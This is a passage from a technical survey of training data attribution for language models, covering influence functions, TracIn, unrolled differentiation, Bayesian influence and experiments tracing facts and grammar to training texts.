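Identifying the training text from which a model learned who founded a church would, in principle, require retraining the model without each candidate text in turn. An influence function uses the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a text, without retraining. Statisticians developed the method, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

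### The classical formula

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples. At this minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now suppose we give one example z slightly more weight by adding ε × L(z) to the average loss, where L(z) is the loss on z and ε is a small number. The gradient at the old minimum becomes ε∇L(z), so further training would move the parameters away from that minimum.

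As the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters settle where the two gradients cancel:

HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test text q, and dividing by ε, gives

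influence of z on q = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative influence means that giving z more weight lowers the loss on q. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in the loss on q is −1/n times the influence.

This works well for a bigram model whose only parameter is the log odds of "London" against "Paris" after "in". Suppose "London" follows "in" 200 times and "Paris" 100 times. The gradient of the loss on "Paris" is 2/3, and the curvature is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The influence of one Paris sentence on "Paris" is −(2/3)² ÷ 2/9 = −2, so removing it should raise the loss by 2/300. Recounting the bigrams without that sentence gives almost exactly this result. The next table repeats the calculation with fewer Paris sentences.

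| Paris sentences (with 200 London sentences) | Estimated rise in the loss on "Paris" after removing one | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.0 | infinite |

The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight, which is accurate when many texts share a pattern. It can badly underestimate the effect of removing the only source of a fact. (A neural network would not give "Paris" a probability of exactly zero, so its loss would rise by a finite amount.)

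Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' resistance. If moving the parameters in the direction z pushes them would raise the loss on many other texts, the curvature in that direction is high and z has little influence. A text about someone no other text mentions should therefore strongly influence the model's answers to questions about that person.

### Why language models break the assumptions

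The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Under these assumptions, the Hessian is invertible and the order of the examples doesn't affect where training ends. Neither the assumptions nor these consequences hold for a large language model.

Training usually stops when the planned text or computing budget runs out, whether or not the parameters have settled. Many different parameter settings would also give about the same loss. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that retraining without an example can therefore change a model for reasons unrelated to that example, such as a different starting point or more training.

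The Hessian is not invertible because some changes to a network's parameters cancel out. In a simple network, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next may leave every prediction the same. The curvature in that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature is 0.0001, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient by 10,000, and setting λ to 0.01 reduces that factor to 99. Scores can therefore depend heavily on λ.

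The order of the data matters in language model training, but the formula uses only the final parameters. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied biographies) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that the formula gives two copies of a text the same score even if the model read one at the start of training and the other at the end. They also show that it approximates the average effect of z over every step at which the model could have read it, implicitly assuming that the parameters, curvature and learning rate stay constant throughout. This assumption fits poorly for a model that passes through an n-gram phase and later builds recall circuits.

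These failures matter in practice. When Wang and colleagues removed single examples while training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, keeping everything else the same, influence functions hardly predicted the results. Bae and colleagues defend the method by arguing that retraining is the wrong comparison. In their experiments, influence functions closely matched the effect of reducing an example's weight in the existing model while keeping the model's other predictions about the same. This quantity is well defined and can help find mislabelled data, but it describes how the finished model would respond to a small change and doesn't explain how the model came to know something.

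### Following the training path

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method called TracIn that starts from the training steps themselves. It adds up how much the loss on q fell at each step that used z. If every step used only one example, the scores of all the examples would add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on q. With small steps, and leaving out a constant for the batch size, the score is about

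TracIn(z, q) = Σ η × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

The sum runs over the steps that used z, and η is the learning rate. A positive score means z helped, which is the opposite of the convention for influence functions. Eichin and colleagues break down Pythia's updates using the same idea.

Replaying every step takes too much computation, so the practical version calculates gradients at only a few checkpoints, as if the model had trained on z at each of them. This discards when the model read z, but the choice of checkpoint still matters. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the full scores better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are small late in training.

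TracIn also treats repeated text differently from methods based on removal. Those methods give every copy of the Lord's Prayer a score near zero, although the model learned the prayer from the copies together. TracIn divides the credit among them. The drawback is that a copy gets credit for lowering the loss even if the model would have learned the same thing from the next copy.

Estimating the effect of a removal requires following what later training does to the change. Unrolled differentiation does this. If the model read z only at step s and training ended at step T, removing z changes the final loss on q by about

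η(s) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × [I − η(T−1)H(T−1)] × … × [I − η(s+1)H(s+1)] × ∇L(z)

The gradient for q comes from the final model, and the gradient for z comes from the model at step s. H(k) is the curvature of the loss on batch k, and the identity matrix I leaves the change as it is. Each bracket shrinks the change in directions where the loss on that batch curves upwards. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 98 per cent of the change, so 13 per cent is left after 100 steps. If the curvature is 0.02 instead, 98 per cent is left after 100 steps.

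The full calculation needs the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues reported in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that the largest model they knew of for which it had been done had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Most of their experiments used three segments and six checkpoints. With only one segment, SOURCE is roughly a damped influence function in which λ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so damping accounts for the limited length of training.

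To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues retrained models on random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the resulting changes. SOURCE did better than the alternatives in nearly every task, including with models whose training was stopped early or that were trained on one dataset and then another. The largest model tested was a GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. But every method became much less accurate at predicting the effect of removing a single example, which is a serious limitation for studying facts that appear in only one text.

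Influence is hard to calculate partly because the effect of one example is small compared with the random variation between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the distribution of models that random training could produce, and estimates it by unrolling.

### The stages that mattered most

Wang and colleagues made the unrolled calculation practical for a model with 410 million parameters by storing compressed gradients during training and then working backwards from the last step. In their formula, an early text's influence on the final model is its own effect on the parameters minus a correction for every later text. The correction is larger when the later text is similar to the early one.

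One example is an early text about quantum computing. It ends up with little influence if many more texts on the subject follow, but keeps more if few do. Losing influence differs from forgetting, because the model may predict texts about quantum computing better than ever, but would have done so without the first one.

They trained the Pythia architecture from scratch on 1 per cent of the Pile and estimated how much each batch affected the final loss on held-out text. Influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the early peak to gradients that are large at first and then shrink quickly, so later training does not erase the initial changes. Texts from the middle come after the gradients have shrunk, and more training follows them to dilute their effect than follows texts from the end.

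In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether these stages matter in practice. They chose training texts whose gradients resembled those of the held-out text, either throughout training or only at certain times. Choosing texts only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96 per cent of the improvement from choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the initial high-influence phase, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half.

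The early peak probably has more to do with general patterns than with facts. The first 2,000 steps covered about 33 million tokens, which is also how much text Chang, Tu and Bergen's small models had been trained on when their predictions were closest to word frequencies. Also, both experiments measured the average loss on web text, which barely changes when a model learns rare facts.

The influence scores need some caution too. Wang and colleagues divided them by the learning rate, which was still rising during the first 2,000 steps, so the earliest batches had a smaller effect than the scores suggest. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, although the models were trained with a variant of Adam. When the researchers continued training an already trained GPT-2 on the Pile, influence did not rise at the end.

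One of their examples does concern memorisation. They trained GPT-2 for three passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles and looked for the texts that most influenced its prediction of a training passage about a military video game. After the second and third passes, the most influential text was the passage itself. After the first, it was a related text about the history of war, which had affected the prediction more than training on the passage had.

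### Influence as a covariance

The methods so far mostly give each text one score for its effect on the final model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead calculate how one text influences another at many points during training. They use the Bayesian influence function, which considers a large collection of slightly different models around a checkpoint and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. For texts i and j, it is

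BIF(i, j) = −Cov( L(i), L(j) )

The covariance is positive if models that predict i well also tend to predict j well. Giving i more weight then favours those models, which lowers the expected loss on j. As in the classical formula, a negative influence means that the text helps.

This calculation doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a model that has settled at a minimum. When the classical assumptions hold and there is enough data, it gives the same answer as the classical formula. To estimate influence this way, Lee and colleagues start from a checkpoint, take many noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back towards the checkpoint, and record the losses along the way. The strength of this pull acts rather like damping, so the estimate still depends somewhat on the settings.

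Now suppose the collection contains two kinds of model, or phases. Models in phase U predict from bigrams, while those in phase V have learned to copy from earlier in the text. The covariance then splits into two parts:

Cov( L(i), L(j) ) = average covariance within each phase + P(U) × P(V) × (Uᵢ − Vᵢ) × (Uⱼ − Vⱼ)

P(U) and P(V) are the shares of the two phases, and Uᵢ and Vᵢ are the average losses on text i in each phase. The last term is the between-phase part, which is large when both phases are common and the average loss on each text differs a lot between them.

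This example uses invented numbers to show the effect. Texts A and B repeat unusual surnames, so copying reduces the loss on A from 5 to 1 and on B from 4 to 2. Text C introduces a new "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley", so copying raises its loss from 1 to 2. At the midpoint, the between-phase influence of A on B is −(0.5 × 0.5 × 4 × 2) = −2. The last column assumes that A also has a constant within-phase influence of −0.5 on C.

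| Share of models that copy | Between-phase influence of A on B | Between-phase influence of A on C | Total influence of A on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.46 |
| 10% | −0.72 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| 50% | −2.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 90% | −0.72 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| 99% | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.46 |

Text A helps with B most while the model is changing from one method to the other. It helps slightly with C before and after the change but does harm during it. Lee and colleagues therefore predict that influence can peak or change sign at transitions between stages of learning. The sign could also change permanently if influence within one stage differs from influence within the next.

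The theory behind this describes an idealised Bayesian learner that switches phases as it gets more data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's connection to ordinary gradient training remains unproven, so support for its predictions has to come from experiments.

### The dog and the sparrow

The first experiment used a small two-layer network that learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Networks of this kind learn broad distinctions first. This one learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another.

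While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example became harmful, because the dog has features that the sparrow lacks. The harm peaked as the network formed this distinction. For the cat, the harm peaked later, when the network was learning to tell cats from dogs.

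Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing its losses throughout training. The results followed a similar pattern, but the researchers had chosen the settings of the Bayesian estimate to match them as closely as possible, so this agreement alone is weak evidence. A separate mathematical derivation for the same network also produced the pattern.

They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched the extremes of the influence curve.

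### Brackets and repeated tokens in Pythia

The language-model experiments mainly used the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters. Lee and colleagues sorted tokens from 600 short sequences into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words, and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a token that follows the same token it followed earlier in the text. They averaged the influence between tokens for each pair of classes, using correlations instead of covariances because correlations were more stable.

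Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of induction patterns on one another began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Other researchers had found that Pythia's copying circuit develops over a similar period.

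The start at step 128 may reflect the learning of common bigrams rather than copying. Pythia is learning these bigrams at around that step, and a common pair such as "of the" counts as an induction pattern if it occurs twice in a sequence. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment. They trained their own 14-million-parameter model, saved it every 100 steps, and measured influence between sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated parts rose suddenly, just after the model's induction heads had begun to form.

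In the strongest test, researchers changed the training itself by multiplying the loss on induction patterns by four, for 500 steps at a time, in a model with three million parameters. All the runs had the same starting parameters and data order.

| When induction patterns had extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Little change |
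| From step 4,000 or 5,000 | Faster formation, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

The same text with the same extra weight could therefore delay or speed up the learning of a skill, depending on when the model trained on it. The experiment used only one set of starting parameters, so the exact windows could easily differ in another run.

These language-model tests all concerned brackets, pieces of words and repeated tokens, not facts. They also averaged over many pairs of tokens, which would hide the effect of any one rare text. Applying the results to fact memorisation is therefore an inference.

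It's plausible that a text's influence changes as the circuit that recalls facts forms. During the plateau in the biography experiments, a text about Marta Berg might help a model answer questions about Marta Lind, because both help to build the circuit. Later, the same text might do harm by linking "Marta" to the wrong birthplace. Nobody has tested this with the Bayesian influence function. There is even less reason to expect a transition for each individual fact, since the probability of a rare fact's answer seems to grow through many small gains.

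At step 128, Pythia had read less than a thousandth of its training text, so an influence analysis at that step mostly covers texts the model may not have seen yet. For these texts, the Bayesian influence function estimates how the model would respond if someone added them. It doesn't show that they contributed to what the model already knew.

### When opposite signs cancel

Adding up influence over training can hide an effect that changes sign. Suppose the dog example lowers the loss on the sparrow by 3 early in training and raises it by 3 later. A method like TracIn would give a total of zero, the same score as an example that never had any effect. Lee and colleagues raise this as a possible weakness of TracIn and SOURCE, though they haven't measured how often this cancellation happens in language models.

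If removing the dog example would leave the final model unchanged, a total influence of zero is the right answer for someone deciding whether to delete it. Lee and colleagues agree that a total can correctly describe the overall effect. But it is a poor guide to how the network learned to distinguish birds from mammals.

Path-based methods can measure influence over part of training as well as in total. SOURCE can calculate the contribution of one segment separately, as Bae and colleagues did for models trained on two datasets in turn. Wang and colleagues tracked how the influence of the same texts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. These methods could therefore reveal opposite effects if the segments are short enough to separate them.

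### From past influence to future training data

Developers would also like to use influence scores to choose what a model should train on next. In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution can help, but that simply giving more weight to the texts with the most past influence would be a mistake. The model may have nothing left to learn from a text that helped to form an ability, while another text may become useful only once the model has learned the necessary basics. The value of a text therefore depends on the model's current state, the other training data and the amount of training left.

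The paper reports no new experiments, but the results on induction heads support its point about timing. A model needs repeated text to learn copying, yet giving that text extra weight too early delayed the learning.

Matlin and colleagues also discuss an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a language model less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Attribution worked much better when Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. Discouraging the model from learning roughly 2 per cent of the tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

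It remains unclear whether such findings apply to new data, or whether a text classifier that needs little compute would do as well. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing the approaches using the same total compute, including the compute needed to calculate influence. They say their position would fail if selection rules based on attribution did not outperform the less compute-intensive methods on new text.

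For facts, a low influence score at the end of training is especially hard to act on. The model may have forgotten the fact, in which case training on the text again could help, or it may have learned the same fact from later texts, in which case another exposure would add little. A developer can check which has happened by testing the model on the fact.

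## Tests of attribution for grammar and for facts

The training texts that state a fact can differ from the texts that the model learned it from. Suppose a model correctly completes "Marta Lind was born in" with "1871". Finding the texts that give this date is a search problem, and anyone can check the results by reading them. Finding the texts that caused the model's answer is harder, because the only direct test is to retrain the model without them. Influence scores estimate a text's causal effect, but researchers first tested them on the search problem, where the right answers are available.

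### Influence scores against keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this problem fact tracing. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia summaries, and looked at facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and got right afterwards. For each fact, they used several methods to rank the sentences that state it together with a few hundred others. One was TracIn, and another compared the model's internal representations of the texts. A third was BM25, a standard search engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight, and doesn't use the language model.

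Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. If the first correct sentence comes 1st for one fact, 2nd for another and 10th for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53. BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn scored 0.62 at best, the internal representations 0.64, and the two combined 0.68.

The comparison may have been unfair to the model-based methods. Sentences about a fact tend to repeat the names in the query, which suits a keyword search. Also, if the model had nearly learned a fact before fine-tuning, its loss could not fall much further and the gradients were small, which Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. They therefore built a second test from 5,000 invented entities with interchangeable names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this test TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 0.88. However, each fact had about 62 supporting examples, so the result may not hold for facts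 with a single source.

A year later, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to the pretraining text of models with up to 50 billion parameters. Some sequences had far more influence than others, but the total influence was spread across many sequences. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that typical outputs don't come from direct memorisation of a few texts. The influence scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order.

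### Texts that state a fact and texts that make it more probable

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured factual support and influence in the same experiment. The researchers, who are not the group that inserted invented passages into OLMo's training text, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced 5,415 facts.

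The TrackStar method compares the gradient of each passage with the gradient of the correct answer at the end of training. It rescales the gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate, and gives less weight to directions that the test questions have in common. Without this last adjustment, many top-ranked passages merely resembled the question template. To measure a passage's effect, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on that passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

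| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 52% | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences labelled as stating each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, but those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

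The number of candidates also had a large effect in the smaller test. TRAK, an older gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 with about 300 distractors per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all the sentences. Good results on small sets of candidates, including those of Akyürek and colleagues, may therefore not carry over to a full training corpus.

Many of TrackStar's top passages supported the answer indirectly. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the kind of name. Such partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Overall, 62 per cent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, which could make the model more likely to produce that name whatever the question.

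The extra training step is an imperfect test of cause because it measures a passage's effect after training has finished. If the model learned a fact from that passage early on, training on it again may have little effect. The test also favours gradient-based methods, since their scores roughly estimate the effect of a small step from the final model.

Chang and colleagues also report that influence and factual support align more closely as models improve. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher in larger models and at later checkpoints. They suggest that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. This is plausible, but the trend in TrackStar's rankings could also mean that better models have gradients that are easier to match to particular facts. The two measures remained far apart even in the largest model, which produced the figures of 0.52 and 0.90 points.

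### Facts and calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the sources of factual answers with those of mathematical reasoning. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical problems to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they ranked five million passages from the pretraining text by their influence on the model's answer.

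A passage that helped a model calculate the slope of one line usually helped with other lines too, and many of the top passages contained a formula or code for calculating slopes. The rankings of passages for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Individual passages also tended to influence factual answers more than mathematical ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The top 500 passages contained the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger one, compared with 7.4 per cent and zero for the mathematical problems.

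The lower figure for the larger model seems to contradict TrackStar's trend, but the larger model was tested on more obscure factual questions, including one about when the Beinecke Library opened. The comparison therefore can't show whether influence follows factual support more closely in larger models.

The five million passages were also only a sample, and no method can find a source outside it. A sample of one passage in 100 will omit the only source of a fact 99 per cent of the time. Even if ten passages state the fact, the sample will omit all of them about 90 per cent of the time. This is a much bigger problem for a rare birth date than for slopes, because thousands of interchangeable texts explain how to calculate a slope.

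In the larger model, the top passages accounted for a smaller share of the total influence for facts than for mathematics, although one might expect a factual answer to depend mostly on a few passages. Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise, but they also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. That would fit the finding that the gain from one exposure fades quickly.

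### Removing the texts and retraining

Akyürek and colleagues knew which examples had taught their model its new facts, because they had added those examples in fine-tuning. In the pretraining studies, a text counted as correct if it stated the fact, whether or not the model had learned the fact from it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked this by retraining.

They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed the sentences that have it from the training text. They then trained one model on all the text and another on what remained after the removal. The useful test items are those that only the full model gets right, since the removed sentences presumably made the difference. For these items, the researchers calculated influence scores in the full model and counted how many of the top ten sentences had the property. They ranked training sentences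 by a contrast:

contrast(z) = influence of z on the correct sentence − influence of z on the incorrect one

Here a positive influence means z helps. For the test pair "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", a training sentence about injuries should help about equally with both versions, so its contrast should be close to zero. A training sentence containing "himself" should help more with the correct version.

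The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The table gives results for training on 5.6 billion tokens. The results in the last column come from K-FAC, the best of three influence methods for grammar, which estimates the curvature of the loss separately for each layer.

| Correct and incorrect versions | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy after removal | Top-ten sentences with the pattern |
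|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so removal cut accuracy to about chance or below for the reflexive pronouns, words like "anymore" and the questions, although the full model was not much better than chance on the questions. Accuracy on "There are few cars" stayed high. In a sample checked by hand, the filter missed 22 per cent of the sentences with this pattern, so the second model could probably still learn it from the remaining ones. The precision of 86 per cent therefore comes from the ability that removal affected least, and from only the 69 test pairs out of 1,000 that the full model got right and the second model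 got wrong.

Most of the other top sentences were still relevant to the grammar. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but "his" agrees with "boy" as "himself" would. When a top sentence contained a reflexive pronoun, it was the same one as in the test sentence 96 per cent of the time. The model may have learned separate rules for "himself" and "themselves" instead of one general rule, though a bias in the scores towards matching words would give the same result.

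For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used 7,731 multiple-choice items, such as one on the capital of Poland. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three wordings. They tested facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming just one of them, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions. Because Common Corpus covered few of the facts, they repeated the experiment with 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

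| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Full model knew | 113 (18.8%) | 659 (20.5%) |
| Model knew after removal | 91 (15.1%) | 556 (17.3%) |
| Facts lost | 52 | 261 |
| Facts gained | 30 | 158 |
| Highest share of top-ten sentences naming both entities | 35% | 26% |

The second model lost 46 per cent of the known facts in Common Corpus and 40 per cent in Wikipedia, but it also got other facts right for the first time, so accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues think the gains came from removing competing answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for instance, a model might stop giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague.

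Chance could also explain many of the changes. The researchers trained each model only once, and the two runs used different data orders. Even two models trained on the same text would answer somewhat different facts correctly, and their gains and losses would balance on average. If all 158 gains on Wikipedia were due to chance, about 158 of the 261 losses probably would be too, which leaves around 100 facts lost because of the removal. If the gains came from removing competitors, the number of facts lost because of the removal could be much closer to 261. Training a second full model with a different data order would show how much of the change is due to chance.

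For the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19 per cent named both. A sentence picked at random from a pool of more than five million would almost never name both, so the scores carry information about facts, though they don't single out the sentences that state them.

BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts here, unlike in the earlier studies. This is mostly because the ranking used the contrast between the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. The words shared by "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" cancel out, so BM25 searches for "France" without "Paris". It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using the correct version alone. For reflexive pronouns, the cancellation helped because it left BM25 searching for "himself", and all of its top ten sentences contained the pattern.

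### Why the fact results are weaker

Incomplete filtering is probably part of the reason that fact accuracy fell only slightly. The filter looked for names and known variants within single sentences, so it could miss a sentence such as "She was born there in 1871". It also kept sentences that mention frequent entities alone. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports a related experiment on facts that a model normally learns between two checkpoints. Removing co-occurrences from the training text in that interval still left accuracy 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Removing every mention of the entities stopped the model from learning the facts at all. It therefore seems that either texts that mention an entity without stating the fact matter, or some texts state the fact in ways that a co-occurrence count misses.

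Removing text could also harm a model for reasons unrelated to facts. This effect is probably small, because the filter removed about 1 per cent of the sentences, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not control for it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes such a control in a study of Persian text, removing sentences at random but keeping all those that mention the entities in question.

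Models can also guess correctly without having learned the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) developed the co-occurrence counts on which Sindlinger and colleagues build. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the earlier study still found some recall of facts with no matched co-occurrence, and attributed it to prior preferences for certain answers and to transfer from related facts. For example, a text saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu can help a model answer that he was born in Hawaii.

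The scoring rule is another reason to suspect prior preferences. Sindlinger and colleagues summed the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, which favours short answers. When they averaged over tokens instead, the Wikipedia model's accuracy was only 7.9 per cent before removal and 7.1 per cent after. On Common Corpus, accuracy rose after removal, from 7.4 to 8.9 per cent. Averaging has its own bias, and the researchers had used the original rule to select facts for removal. Even so, the results depend so much on how answer length is treated that they are weak evidence of what the models know.

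These explanations help account for the small fall in accuracy, but less for the low precision, which the researchers measured only on facts that the model did lose after removal. Precision is probably low partly because the count treats every sentence naming only one entity as a miss, although the researchers removed many such sentences too. If some of those sentences contributed to the fact, their high scores were correct. Facts that the second model lost by chance would also lower precision, since no particular text caused the loss.

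The scores also have flaws. About 22 per cent of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Rescaling gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. The calculation is also somewhat unstable. In a small check on grammatical patterns, two ways of applying K-FAC to the same model produced rankings with correlations as low as 0.20, although precision in the top ten differed by at most six points. Still, in nearly all comparisons, precision was higher for facts the full model had learned than for those it hadn't, so the scores seem to reflect something about learning and not only shared words.

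Retraining could show how many of the apparent misses are real causes. Researchers would remove the top-ranked sentences that name only one entity, and compare the result with removing an equal number of random sentences about the same entity. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a similar test by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. Nobody seems to have run such a test for facts in pretraining.

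Sindlinger and colleagues also did not track when the models read each sentence. They computed scores only at the final checkpoint, after a single pass through the training data in which the learning rate fell to zero. A sentence's influence can change or reverse during training, so a sentence that taught the model a fact halfway through could have an unremarkable score at the end. They suggest testing whether influence functions work better for examples read early or late.

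### Matching the form of a question

An influence query contains a form as well as a fact, and a training text may match only the form. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two for fine-tuning examples. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied knowledge entropy.) They rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They then measured how similar the gradients of two sets of answers were, correcting for noise within each set:

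alignment(A, B) = c(A, B) / √( c(A, A) × c(B, B) )

Here c is the average cosine between the gradients of two different questions. If c is 0.10 within each set and 0.04 between the two sets, the alignment is 0.4. The researchers found roughly this value for different benchmarks with the same type of answer format. For the same questions in different types of format, the alignment was about zero. The pattern held across several model families, and in OLMo from one billion training tokens to four trillion.

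Kim and colleagues found that LESS, a gradient-based selection method, favoured examples with single-letter answers when choosing training data for a multiple-choice benchmark. Such examples were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the pool. They may still be useful, because training on the right format often improves a model's score. An influence score can therefore be a good estimate of cause and still mislead someone looking for the source of a fact. The experiment covers only the answers in fine-tuning examples, so it can't show how far the same problem affects pretraining documents.

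Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid this dependence on the wording of one test text. They replace its loss with a measure of how strongly a concept is present inside the model:

concept score(x) = v · a(x)

The list of numbers a(x) is the model's internal state at one layer when it processes x, and v is a direction in that space that researchers have linked to a concept such as "evil" or flattery. The influence calculation estimates how each training example affects this score.

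To test it, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. For their main model, removal based on concept influence worked best on all four datasets. A much simpler method, comparing each example's internal state directly with v, was about 20 times as fast and often did nearly as well as ordinary influence functions.

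This approach suits behaviour that many texts encourage, because a direction for the concept can be estimated from many examples. It would probably not help trace where a model learned Marta Lind's year of birth, since a direction for birth dates in general would point to everyone else's biographies. Kowal and colleagues did not test individual facts.

### A reflexive pronoun and a birth date

Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself", and also gives Marta Lind's year of birth as 1871, a date that appears only in a parish history. The next table shows possible results of retraining. The accuracies resemble those reported by Sindlinger and colleagues, but the probabilities are invented.

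| Text removed before retraining | Accuracy on reflexive pronouns | Probability of "1871" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.60 |
| One sentence containing "himself" | 75% | 0.60 |
| All sentences with reflexive pronouns | 50% | 0.60 |
| The parish history | 75% | 0.01 |

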